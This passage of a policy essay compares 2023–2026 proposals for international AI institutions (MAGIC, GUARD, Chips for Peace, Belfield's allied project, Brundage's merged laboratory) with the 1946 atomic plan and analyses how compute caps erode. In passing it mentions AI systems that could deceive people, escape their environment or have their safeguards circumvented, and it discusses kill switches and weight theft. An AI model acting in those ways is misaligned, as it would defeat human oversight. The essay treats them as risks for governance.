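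The 1946 consultants wanted to spread the Authority's plants among countries for a similar reason. But a country that seized a plant would still have needed time to make bombs, whereas a thief who copies a model's weights has the model at once. Sharing among laboratories also makes theft more likely. If five laboratories each held everything and each had an independent 2% chance of a theft per year, the chance of at least one theft would be almost 10% a year. Bengio's safeguard also requires the defending systems to work, and in June he had written that he would not trust good AI alone to protect people from bad AI.

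He wanted the laboratories to be nonprofit and independent of governments, although governments would provide most of the money. Investors would push for products and market share, and a company would keep its discoveries to itself. A government might use the research for military advantage or against its opponents at home. The laboratories' rules would therefore forbid them to seek military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would set common standards and might pool computing resources and some funding. It would also work with a body representing all countries, perhaps linked to the United Nations, since non-members would need some of the safety methods too.

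The laboratories would keep their defensive methods and any advances in AI capability confidential, but share safe applications in areas such as medicine. Bengio expected publication to help attackers get around the defences, whereas LAION expected it to expose dangers.

The September proposal does not give the network a monopoly. Bengio worries that licensing and limits on open-source models could leave a few laboratories with excessive power, which is partly why he puts so much weight on how the network's members are governed. The proposal relies on national regulation and treaties for enforcement against outsiders. He cites military secrecy and the fear of nuclear war that led to arms control talks after 1945 as precedents, but does not mention the Baruch Plan.

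### Ho and colleagues on the limits of a joint laboratory

Bengio was one of eleven co-authors of a more cautious paper that appeared two months before his article. Lewis Ho, Allan Dafoe and one other co-author worked at Google DeepMind, and Dafoe had earlier studied the Baruch Plan with Waqar Zaidi. Miles Brundage was at OpenAI, and most of the rest were at universities. That August, Ho (2023) summarized the paper in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* and cited Hogarth's CERN-like project as an example of the public discussion behind it.

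The full paper, by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), also titled *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, starts from the jobs that might need doing internationally and groups them into four possible institutions:

| Institution | Main job | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on benefits and risks | The UN's climate panel and similar bodies for biodiversity and the ozone layer | Little research to draw on; political pressure |
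| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries meet them and perhaps monitor compliance | The international agencies for civil aviation and atomic energy, and the Financial Action Task Force | Technology moves faster than standards; countries need a reason to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Acquire or develop advanced AI and give more countries access to it | The vaccine alliance Gavi, the Global Fund, the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank and the Atomic Development Authority | Sharing useful systems may spread dangerous ones |
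| AI Safety Project | Do technical safety research on a large scale | CERN and ITER, the international fusion experiment | Getting access to models; drawing researchers away from companies |

None of the four would have a monopoly, and Ho and colleagues avoid giving them much power to compel. The Governance Organization might monitor countries, but its members would apply the pressure, for instance by refusing to import AI from jurisdictions it had not certified. Countries already bar flights from jurisdictions that the civil aviation agency has not certified.

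Ho and colleagues cite the 1946 Authority as an example of an organisation that holds and controls a powerful technology. The Collaborative would take on only part of that role. It could simply pay companies for access to their systems, and it might offer safe technology to countries that accept stricter regulation, much as the Authority would have leased out denatured fuel. But denaturing has no obvious equivalent in AI. Ho and colleagues warn that an AI system strong enough to defend against dangerous AI could probably be seriously misused itself.

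The AI Safety Project is the closest of the four to the joint laboratories that others were proposing. It would bring together leading researchers, engineers and a large supply of compute to study how to make advanced AI reliable and harder to misuse. Its work would include testing models for dangerous capabilities, finding training methods that reduce them, and working out how to monitor systems in use. Ho and colleagues expected companies, civil society groups and governments such as those of the United States and Britain to lead it at first, with wider membership later. It would publish its safety findings, while members could own other inventions or license them cheaply. It would get its advanced models through agreements with the companies that built them.

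That arrangement leads to most of their objections. Safety researchers may do better work close to the people who build the models, and companies would have fewer in-house safety experts if these researchers left for the Project. Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments as a partial remedy. Companies might also refuse access, because visiting researchers could copy a model's weights, use its answers to imitate it, or learn enough about its design to rebuild it. Any of these could hurt the company's business and spread dangerous technology.

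Restricting membership and dividing up information would reduce the security risk. Some research also needs less access. Researchers can develop tests for dangerous behaviour by sending queries to a model, while studying its internal workings requires the weights, though perhaps not those of the newest model. Chatham House, a London policy institute, is more hopeful and suggests that a CERN for AI might be unusually well placed to negotiate access to several companies' systems and compare them. Ho and colleagues leave open whether the Project would be the best way to do safety research. Some of them worked for companies that stood to lose staff and secrets to it, but their objections would apply to any laboratory that depends on other organisations' models.

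Ho and colleagues also worried about the longer term, citing estimates that the compute cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $1 million four years later. A fixed compute threshold like the one OpenAI had suggested would therefore miss increasingly capable systems. They thought governments might eventually have to consider controlling the inputs to AI, such as chips, despite the burden on ordinary uses.

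An exclusive laboratory would avoid two of the problems Ho and colleagues raise, because its safety researchers would work beside the people building the most advanced models, and it would not have to ask a company for access to models. Theft would matter more, because the laboratory would hold the only models of that kind. Ho and colleagues do not discuss such a monopoly, but in October Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed one in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*.

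## October 2023: The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)

Ian Hogarth sketched his "Island" in a newspaper essay and left its enforcement to a future agreement. Six months later, Hausenloy and colleagues described what that agreement might contain. They proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would be exclusive, meaning that no other institution in the world could develop advanced AI. It would also be focused on safety, highly secure, and collective, meaning that many countries would support it and share what it produced.

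Jason Hausenloy was at a school in Singapore, Claire Dennis at Princeton University and Andrea Miotti at the AI company Conjecture. Their paper is a short outline of one possible scenario, with many of the working details in footnotes. They note that people disagree about what AGI means but do not settle on a definition. In practice, their ban would cover any model trained with more than a set amount of compute.

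Many proposals of 2023 relied on testing a model after its developer had finished it. Hausenloy and colleagues thought this was too late, because a system's abilities may grow quickly during training. Governments restrict biological weapons without waiting for someone to build one. They concluded that someone has to monitor training and be able to stop it, and that this requires a monopoly, with one central facility and a ban everywhere else.

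The last step of the argument does not follow, since inspectors could in principle watch training at several companies and halt it there. The paper later makes a better argument for a monopoly when it points out that competition rewards whoever takes the fewest precautions. A laboratory with no rivals could wait without being overtaken.

### The ban and how to enforce it

Nobody outside MAGIC would be allowed to train a model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. Miotti later described 10^24 as around the size of ChatGPT, so the ban would have started at about the level companies had already reached.

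One variant, suggested in a footnote, has two thresholds instead of one. Developers above a lower "Frontier Threshold" would face closer monitoring, strict reporting and regular audits by their own governments. Training above a higher "Horizon Threshold" would be illegal by default. Another variant adds a "compute bank", through which outside researchers could use MAGIC's computers remotely while its staff watched what they ran.

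Enforcement would begin with cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power. Almost every AI developer works with one, and member governments would order the providers to refuse any training run above the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues thought this would need no new domestic monitoring, because providers already track the size of their customers' runs. That seems optimistic, since a customer could split a run between two providers, and Google, which trains its own models as well as renting out computers, would be enforcing the limit on itself.

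Member countries would also have to verify each other's compliance. The paper compares this to proposals for an "IAEA for AI", in which inspectors might need physical access to data centres. MAGIC therefore depends on inspecting facilities other than its own, though the inspectors' job would be easier than under OpenAI's scheme because they would check whether a training run was too large rather than whether it was safe.

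For the longer term, the three authors wanted governments to track AI chips. In 2023 most businesses could buy Nvidia's H100, a chip specialised for AI, and nobody tracked where it went. Lennart Heim, who studies compute, estimated that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough hardware to train a leading model. That number would grow as chips became cheaper and investors put in more money. Members would keep a directory of chips and block exports of chips, chip designs and chipmaking machines to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

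The paper proposes controlling compute because it is physical, easy to detect, and needed by every kind of AI, whereas data and algorithms change from one model to the next. It acknowledges that the scheme works only while compute remains a good proxy for capability, and that better algorithms could make it a poor one. It also cites research suggesting that developers could not keep increasing compute at the current rate for long. MAGIC would respond by lowering the compute threshold over time, funding safety research, and having a monitoring agency check that developers follow the best safety methods.

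### Match existing models, then stop if necessary

MAGIC's researchers would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4, rather than try to build the most powerful AI as soon as possible. They would look for designs that people can understand and that have known limits. Their first target would be a provably safe system that matches existing models. They would slowly extend its abilities if they succeeded. If they could not prove it safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

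This rule is the paper's most distinctive, and it is unusually strict. Nobody in 2023 could prove that a system like GPT-4 was safe, so MAGIC might have spent years at its first step. The paper mentions a few candidate designs. "Cognitive emulation" would imitate human reasoning so that a system's limits are predictable. The "open agency" model would separate a system's picture of the world from the parts that plan and act. The paper also argues that safe human-level minds must be possible, because humans are an example.

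Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little evidence that these designs work, and that research on them could be slow. They want the ban because they expect opaque systems that use more compute to outperform safer ones. They also worry that MAGIC could learn to get the same ability out of a much smaller opaque model. If the method leaked, somebody could apply it to the largest existing models and make them far more powerful. They would therefore vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

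### A sealed site in a neutral country

MAGIC's computers would use specialised encrypted hardware and have no connection to outside networks. Guards, cameras and biometric locks would protect the building. Scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and accept monitoring of their private lives. They could go to prison for disclosing secrets, and could not join similar projects after they left. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest putting the site in a neutral, stable country like Singapore, which has technical expertise and good relations with both the United States and China.

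The MAGIC paper cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. It is a poor example because MAGIC would have to keep secrets from rival governments. The Manhattan Project hid its purpose from the public, but the Soviet Union had spies inside it, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos.

The paper also warns that centralisation could hold back safety research, since many groups trying different approaches would probably make faster progress. Researchers could do much of the work remotely, so they would not all need to live in one place. Citing Bengio, the paper suggests an alternative network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. It acknowledges that a network would be harder to secure and control.

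### Members, benefits and politics

A treaty would create MAGIC. Powerful countries such as the United States and China could champion it with a first group of supporters, but they would have to make an early, credible promise that every other country could join. Countries with no chance of leading in AI would gain some influence over its development and a share of the results.

The first results would be scientific. MAGIC could start with narrow systems, built for one kind of task, and extend the work of AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Members could share medical discoveries evenly, because passing them on to one more country costs little. If MAGIC later built general systems that people could control, those systems might automate a large part of the economy. Members would then have to divide the profits, which would probably be the hardest negotiation in the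 scheme. The paper calls for an equitable mechanism but does not design one.

Wide membership also conflicts with secrecy, as Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge. They propose that every member take part in the ban but that only a few people be admitted to the advanced research. These people would be chosen for expertise, security, freedom from conflicts of interest and, where possible, a spread of nationalities. Hausenloy and colleagues expect countries to accept this for the economic benefits and the added safety.

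The paper deliberately leaves aside whether governments would agree to the proposal and which laws would enforce the ban. It says only that the United States and a few other countries, which together oversee most advanced AI development, might begin with national bans and later turn these into a treaty. Leaving out agreement and enforcement is reasonable in a sketch, but those questions include most of what defeated the 1946 plan. The paper also does not say how members would vote, or whether any would have a veto.

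### *Taking control* and the *TIME* essay

Miotti, writing alone, took the idea to a wider audience in a *TIME* essay, *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*. The essay had already appeared by 23 September, when a user named Peter (2023) linked to it in a post with the same title. In the essay, the M in MAGIC stands for "Multilateral". It compares the scheme with research on lethal pathogens, which governments ban or confine to a few high-security laboratories while ordinary drug research carries on under a regulator.

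Miotti's history of nuclear control skips from the bombs of 1945 to the founding of CERN in 1952 and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. He credits these institutions, among others, with helping humanity survive, though CERN did fundamental physics and controlled no weapons. He also says that limiting compute would resemble how the world already handles uranium. But countries today may own uranium, and the IAEA checks what many of them do with it. A plan proposed in 1946, during the years his history skips, would have allowed only one international body to handle uranium.

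In October 2023, Miotti wrote *Taking control*, a set of recommendations for the AI Safety Summit that Britain was about to host. It presented MAGIC as one of three policies, alongside a global cap on compute and compulsory proof of safety. He argued against the voluntary policies that AI companies had begun to publish, under which a company tests its own models for dangerous abilities. He objected that a company could keep developing a model until somebody showed that it was dangerous, and could drop its rules if it thought a competitor was behaving worse.

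*Taking control* gives MAGIC more power than the earlier paper did. MAGIC itself would set two thresholds and revise them. Above the "moratorium threshold", initially 10^24 FLOP, only MAGIC could train models. Between that and a lower "danger threshold", for which Miotti gives no number, a company could go ahead if it convinced a regulator certified by MAGIC that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Below the danger threshold MAGIC would have no role. A moratorium threshold that is too high would let someone build AGI outside MAGIC, while one that is too low would delay harmless work. (Miotti's text has the two the wrong way round.)

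Companies would have to prove safety before training. Miotti suggests they might show, for example, that they understand how the system reaches conclusions, that it cannot deceive people on its own initiative, and that getting around its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. He admits that experts do not know how to show this. Until they learn, the middle tier would also amount to a ban, and the danger threshold would be the limit that companies faced in practice.

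He also proposes a "kill switch". Officials would watch for signs of danger, raise an alarm, and order developers or data centres to stop a training run or withdraw a model from use. They would practise every few months. In one drill, the government would imagine that users had found a way to make ChatGPT carry out serious cyberattacks, then have OpenAI take the service offline for a few minutes. This is the most practical part of the plan because a government could do it without a treaty or a monopoly.

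In Miotti's timetable, one major country, preferably the United States or Britain, would first cap compute and build a kill switch at home. It would then draft a treaty and present it at a second summit after six months, and most of the leading AI powers would sign within a year. Countries that refused would face export controls on chips and possibly sanctions. No such treaty followed. Miotti cited a British poll in which 78% supported a "global watchdog" for powerful AI and 74% wanted the government to keep AI from reaching superhuman capabilities. A watchdog is closer to the IAEA than to MAGIC, which was meant to build very powerful AI eventually if its researchers could show that it was safe. Miotti developed the scheme further in *A Narrow Path* in 2024.

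### How quickly a fixed cap loosens

Lewis Ho and his co-authors had already warned in 2023 that a fixed compute threshold would miss increasingly capable systems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly better methods and data reduce the compute that a given capability takes. (Their lead author is Anson Ho, of the research group Epoch AI.)

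They first put models and tests on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, and fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Then they related capability C to training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Meta used one recipe at several sizes within each generation, so the differences in capability within a generation come from compute. The average value of k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

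Suppose governments had set MAGIC's cap at 10^24 FLOP in October 2023 and never changed it. With a sixfold reduction each year, the compute needed for the same performance would have fallen by a factor of 216 after three years, to about 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Anyone could then lawfully reach the performance the cap was meant to forbid with less than half a percent of the permitted compute. A developer who used all of it would get the performance that required about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023.

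The change in hardware is just as large. An H100 might perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. A server with eight of them would need about ten years to perform 10^24 operations, and 17 days to perform 4.6 × 10^21.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Anson Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 (no improvement at all) to 50, mostly because k varies so much between the three LLaMA generations. When they looked only at the models with the best methods for their time, they got about nine. Other estimates of the annual gain differ too, and compounding over three years spreads them far apart:

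| Annual gain | Basis | FLOP needed in October 2026 for what took 10^24 in October 2023 | Time on one eight-chip server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9× | Small training runs, 2019–2025 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 18 months |
| 3× | Older estimate, 2012–2023 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4 months |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 4.6 × 10^21 | 17 days |
| 9× | Ho and colleagues, best methods | 1.4 × 10^21 | 5 days |
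| 16× | Catching up, low estimate | 2.4 × 10^20 | 21 hours |
| 60× | Catching up, high estimate | 4.6 × 10^18 | 24 minutes |

The two highest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The post measures how fast the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls, which is the right measure for a cap. But a commenter on the post thought the result too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests. Some developers also save compute by training a small model on the answers of a stronger one. If MAGIC's ban worked, outsiders would have no newer, stronger model to copy unless MAGIC released one.

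Gains may also be smaller in small training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements do little at low compute but help more as compute grows. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, using each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data cut the compute they needed by a factor of 12, and better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two multiply, the total gain is a factor of about 44, or 1.9 per year. This is probably a lower bound for models near MAGIC's cap, because the runs were 100,000 times smaller than the cap and the tests were fairly easy.

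### Would lowering the cap work?

Hausenloy and colleagues foresaw the problem, and the obvious response is to lower the threshold. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, MAGIC would have to halve the threshold every four and a half months to keep it equally strict. Miotti's *Taking control* has the treaty's members meet at least once a year to discuss changes. If they lowered the cap only once a year, then by the end of each year it would allow models equivalent to those trained with six times the intended compute. MAGIC would also have to guess the rate of improvement, and the best available estimates differ by more than a factor of ten.

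Each cut to the cap makes enforcement harder. At 10^24 FLOP, governments could watch a few dozen organisations with thousands of chips. If the cap fell to 4.6 × 10^21, they would have to watch anyone who could run a good server for two or three weeks, including many universities and ordinary businesses, and it would be difficult to keep the promise to leave most AI work alone. A lower cap also does nothing about models that people trained lawfully the year before and still have the weights for.

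The ban itself would change the rate of improvement, though it is hard to say in which direction. Researchers test new methods by training models, so a cap could slow progress by ruling out large experiments. It could also speed progress up, because efficiency would be the only lawful way for a company to get ahead.

A low cap does start with some margin. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In a forum thread the next day, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need, and guessed that a model as good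 as one of Anthropic's best would still take about 10^26 FLOP. If that is right, MAGIC's cap would be 100 times too low for such a model, a margin that would last about two and a half years at a sixfold gain each year.

Some developers now discuss limits based on what a model can do. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) responds to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to base limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss doesn't measure improvements from later stages. Radar Digital notes that three successive Claude models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Testing the finished model would catch those gains, but Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a monopoly because they thought testing after training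 was too late.

### MAGIC and the Authority of 1946

Hausenloy and colleagues never mention the Atomic Development Authority, and the precedents they do cite each support only one part of the design. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but manufacturers had a substitute for those chemicals, and safe AI designs do not yet exist. CERN and ITER concentrate expensive equipment in one place, but neither has a monopoly. The paper also cites TRIPS, the trade agreement on intellectual property, for giving poorer countries access to medicines, but the agreement mainly obliges countries to protect patents and allows that access through exceptions.

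The Authority would have combined a ban, an international operator and shared benefits in one institution, and MAGIC resembles it more than any of the precedents in the paper:

| Feature of the 1946 Authority | MAGIC |
|---|---|
| Nations and citizens lose the right to do dangerous work | Kept, for training above the compute threshold |
| An international body owns and runs that work | Kept, though governments and cloud providers police everyone else |
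| It controls the raw material from the mine onwards | Weakened to tracking chips and restricting exports |
| Safe work stays in national and private hands, under licence | Kept, mostly without licences |
| It does its own research, including dangerous research | Kept, as its main job |
| Plants and stockpiles are spread among countries | Dropped in favour of one neutral site |
| The leading state hands over knowledge and plants in stages | Absent |

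The first two features give MAGIC the same "red light". A large training run outside MAGIC would break the rules whatever its purpose, just as any privately run uranium mine would have under the 1946 plan. The sharing of benefits also has a counterpart in that plan. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said the Authority's charter should apportion contributions and benefits justly among nations.

The third feature is much weaker in MAGIC. Companies would still own thousands of chips and use them for lawful work, and a forbidden training run would differ from a permitted one mainly in length. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb also did not fall by a factor of 200 in three years.

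Dropping the sixth feature removes the 1946 plan's protection against seizure. Anyone who seized MAGIC's only site would have the world's most advanced AI, and everyone else would have nothing comparable because they had obeyed the ban on building it. A small neutral host is less likely than a great power to seize the site, but it is also less able to stop someone else from doing so. Spreading copies among several countries would restore the protection but make theft more likely, as with Bengio's network. The variant with up to ten laboratories comes closest to the 1946 rule, but its purpose is scientific variety, and it does not bar one country from hosting several laboratories.

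On the seventh feature, the paper does not say how MAGIC would get the models, staff and trade secrets it needs to begin at the level of GPT-4. In 2023 these belonged to private companies, most of them American. The order of events would also be less favourable to the United States than in the 1946 plan, which let it keep its bombs through the early stages. Under MAGIC the United States would probably stop its own companies before any treaty bound China or gave anyone the right to inspect Chinese data centres.

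## 2024: Treaty designs built around one merged project

Hausenloy and colleagues described a monopoly but not how governments might agree to one. In 2024, several writers started with the agreement instead. Under their plans, regulators would license companies, inspectors would visit data centres, and export rules would determine who could buy chips. A joint laboratory usually comes late in these plans, and one plan doesn't include a laboratory.

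### *A Narrow Path* and GUARD

Miotti and his co-authors published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. By then he was running ControlAI, a nonprofit he had founded to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. The plan has three phases. In Phase 0, countries pass laws to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1, they create international institutions so that the laws survive rivalry between states. One of these institutions is a joint laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). In Phase 2, scientists learn to measure and predict intelligence, then build AI that could transform the economy but would remain a tool.

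Miotti discussed the plan on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. In the episode, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, he says superintelligence is likely to arrive in three to 15 years if nobody intervenes. He chose 20 years for the ban because governments are slow to build institutions and a new science takes time to develop. He also wanted a number that he and his co-authors could test each measure against, by asking whether it would hold for that long.

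Phase 0 would forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems and systems that can break out of the environment they run in. Developers would have to keep their models' abilities within known limits, and would need a licence to train a large one. The ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems covers only "found systems", meaning software produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by a programmer. This definition exempts ordinary software but includes ChatGPT and almost every other useful AI product, since training is a form of optimisation.

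*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a comparison of eight proposals for international AI agreements, attributes two kinds of limit to Miotti. Training runs above 10^25 FLOP would need a licence or monitoring, and those above 10^27 FLOP would be banned. Computing speed would be regulated above 10^17 operations a second and banned above 10^19. An H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so regulation would start at around 100 chips and the ban at around 10,000. An installation running just under the banned speed would need 10^8 seconds, or more than three years, to reach 10^27 FLOP, which would give inspectors time to notice.

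The training ban is a thousand times looser than MAGIC's, and no model that existed in 2024 came near it. But it would not be enough by itself for 20 years. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability only threefold a year, half the central estimate for recent progress, the total reduction over 20 years would be about 3.5 billion-fold. One H100 could then do in about five minutes what had once taken 10^27 FLOP. A ban would probably slow that progress, but it would have to slow it enormously. In the interview, Miotti accepts that compute is only a proxy for capability and says policy should not depend on it alone. The plan therefore relies heavily on its rule against AI improving AI, which is much harder to check than the size of a data centre.

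GUARD, like MAGIC, would have no lawful competitors. But MAGIC and its ban were meant to start together, whereas in *A Narrow Path* the restrictions come first. Governments could therefore act before agreeing on how to run a laboratory. However, a country might have to restrict its own companies for some time before any international body could offer it something in return.

The plan would be difficult to carry out in China because it relies on national regulators independent enough to halt a training run, prosecute individuals or, in the extreme case, dissolve a company and auction its assets. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party, and local officials might shield a laboratory that brought investment and prestige to their region. During the anti-smog campaign of 2013–2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled air monitors until Beijing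 sent its own inspection teams. Foreign inspection, which China already accepts at civil nuclear plants, might work better than an independent regulator.

*A Narrow Path* keeps several features of the 1946 Authority. It bans the dangerous work, assigns the research to a joint body, and allows less dangerous work under licence. It would control materials less strictly, since companies would still own chips and governments would only limit how many they could run together. When the podcast's host suggested that such controls were authoritarian, Miotti replied that nobody may build a nuclear weapon in their backyard either, and he credited countries and scientists on both sides of the Iron Curtain with keeping the nuclear world stable. That stability came from arms control between states that kept their bombs, whereas the 1946 plan would have taken the bombs away.

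Other treaty drafts are similar. The Centre for International Governance Innovation's *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would allow very high-risk AI only inside an international joint laboratory. Alongside the laboratory, it would create a council, a commission, an agency and a body to settle disputes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, covers several that reserve the most advanced work for a single laboratory.

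### Chips for Peace

A treaty also needs some way to make countries join and stay. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) suggested using the supply of AI chips for this. The United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the AI chip supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them.

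Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and jointly keeping outsiders from undercutting those efforts. A central organisation would negotiate safety standards, and each member would write them into its own law. O'Keefe relies on inspections by the organisation, reviews by other members, and the intelligence services of powerful states to catch members who cheat. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to chips and models. Most willing states could join, though he leaves open whether that should include non-democracies.

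Under the scheme, companies would continue to build and own the models, with no joint laboratory or monopoly. Poorer members could choose from subsidised access, help adapting models to local needs, computing capacity and cash. O'Keefe saw a danger in sharing chips or model weights, because a country could leave the agreement and keep them.

He thought the arrangement would work best if private companies did most of the frontier work, since a government may find it harder to regulate its own projects than somebody else's. This concern counts against proposals for governments to own the only frontier laboratory. The 1946 Authority would have had the same problem, because it would have both run dangerous plants and been the main judge of their safety.

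O'Keefe takes his nuclear history from the years after the 1946 plan failed. His title refers to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, in which the United States offered to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy under safeguards. His other models are the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and COCOM, the committee through which Western countries coordinated Cold War export controls. He points out that chips are an imperfect parallel to highly enriched uranium because they have far more harmless uses.

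### Belfield's inspectors and central facility

That same month the Future of Life Institute recommended a $15,000 grant to Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, for a project that combined a joint laboratory with the same kind of chip controls. The Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes his proposal for two institutions that would reinforce each other. An International AI Agency would monitor and verify. Only countries that signed a verifiable commitment to safe practices could import chips in large numbers. A "CERN for AI" would run frontier training in one facility and share the models with others under the agency's supervision.

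The resulting paper appeared in September and was less international than the summary suggested. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued that a project shared between the United States and China was neither feasible nor desirable. CERN does basic science with few military uses, whereas he considered frontier AI a strategic asset that an adversary would try to steal. He replaced the CERN model with a partnership between the American government, its allies and Western companies, and compared it to the programme that built the F-35 fighter. In that programme allies pay different amounts and get different levels of access, and the United States comes first. (He concedes that it is also notorious for delays and overspending.)

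The plan in his paper has four parts: countries regulate frontier AI at home, the agency harmonises and checks their rules, a Secure Chips Agreement denies advanced chips to countries that fail the check, and the partnership is the fourth. He expected the agency, too, to begin without China.

Chips suit this purpose because they go out of date. A country cannot stockpile enough to stay competitive, so it has to keep qualifying for new ones. Belfield would give each advanced chip an identity number and record who holds it, with random audits. Later chips could have built-in controls, such as one that blocks a training run until several parties have approved it with cryptographic signatures, giving each of them a veto. He drew on his earlier work with Sastry and colleagues (2024). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* discusses a joint AI megaproject and estimates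 that the chips in question are only about one in 400,000 of all chips, so the rules could leave nearly all computing unaffected.

The partnership would reach something close to a monopoly without a ban. It would start with a pilot, ordering the next generation of chips in advance and training one model. If that went well, it would buy each new generation and train a larger model, roughly every one to two years. Eventually chipmakers would sell their newest chips mainly, or even only, to the partnership, which would resell them to licensed bodies when it moved to the next generation. A company could legally train any model it liked, but with older chips.

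This monopoly depends on staying ahead. If the partnership stopped for several years because it could not make a model safe, outsiders with old chips and better methods would gradually catch up. MAGIC's ban was meant to let its researchers wait as long as they needed.

The partnership would hold the models. It could let people in member countries use them remotely, or send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which could then adapt them. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships low-enriched fuel to power stations under IAEA supervision. It is also close to the 1946 consultants' proposal to lease denatured fuel. But a licensed body could copy the weights, which a power station cannot do with fuel, or train the model further to restore abilities its makers had removed. Belfield proposes monitoring the licensed bodies for both.

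He expected the American government to make the decisions, and allies to be informed and consulted. The computers would be in the United States, under American security. Allies could object or leave, and some had leverage, since the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea supply essential parts of the chip industry. If the United States shut them out, they might attempt their own project, though he doubted that the Asian allies would risk losing American protection. Allies have reason to want firm terms in advance, because Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project and the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war.

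The case for pooling rests largely on cost. Belfield expected that by 2030 a frontier run could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, in a five-gigawatt data centre, and require an investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, which very few companies could afford. He warned that his scenarios would lose much of their appeal if better algorithms made such runs unnecessary. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that this has partly happened. An allied project might still be safer or more legitimate than a private one, but those are political arguments, and Belfield rated it the least feasible of the options he compared.

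### Brundage's merger in four steps

In late 2024, after leaving OpenAI, Miles Brundage published *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision for a “CERN for AI”*, a long sketch of how existing laboratories might combine. He wrote it after students asked him why the idea was controversial and he was unhappy with his answer. He decided that the real obstacle was the lack of a detailed plan that took account of what companies and countries want.

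His project would be civilian, and would grow from a small coalition into the world's leading developer of AI. It would go through four overlapping steps:

1. Members design and build secure chips and data centres.
2. They work together on safety research, and agree on how to develop AI far beyond human intelligence while keeping it aligned with human values.
3. They pool computing power, engineers and technical secrets, and build it.
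4. They distribute the results around the world, often as smaller or weaker versions of the best model.

Security comes first because pooled advances would otherwise be stolen. Brundage wanted the highest of the five levels of protection for model weights defined by RAND, an American research organisation, which should prevent theft by even the most capable state. In September 2024 Belfield wrote that no company had reached level three. According to Brundage, the data centres of the time were either large and insecure or secure and small, and governments would have to push for improvements because companies had little power over chip designers while chips were in such demand. Members might also divide up technical secrets to limit what one defector could reveal, although he worried that too much of this would make outsiders distrust the project.

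In the second step, companies would try to break each other's safeguards, since some of the best people for that job now work for competitors. The companies would also merge their safety policies into one, and the public would have a say in how much risk to accept. Brundage asks, for example, whether a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would be acceptable in exchange for the next level of capability. If the members could not meet the agreed standard, they could slow down, but only while they kept their lead over outsiders.

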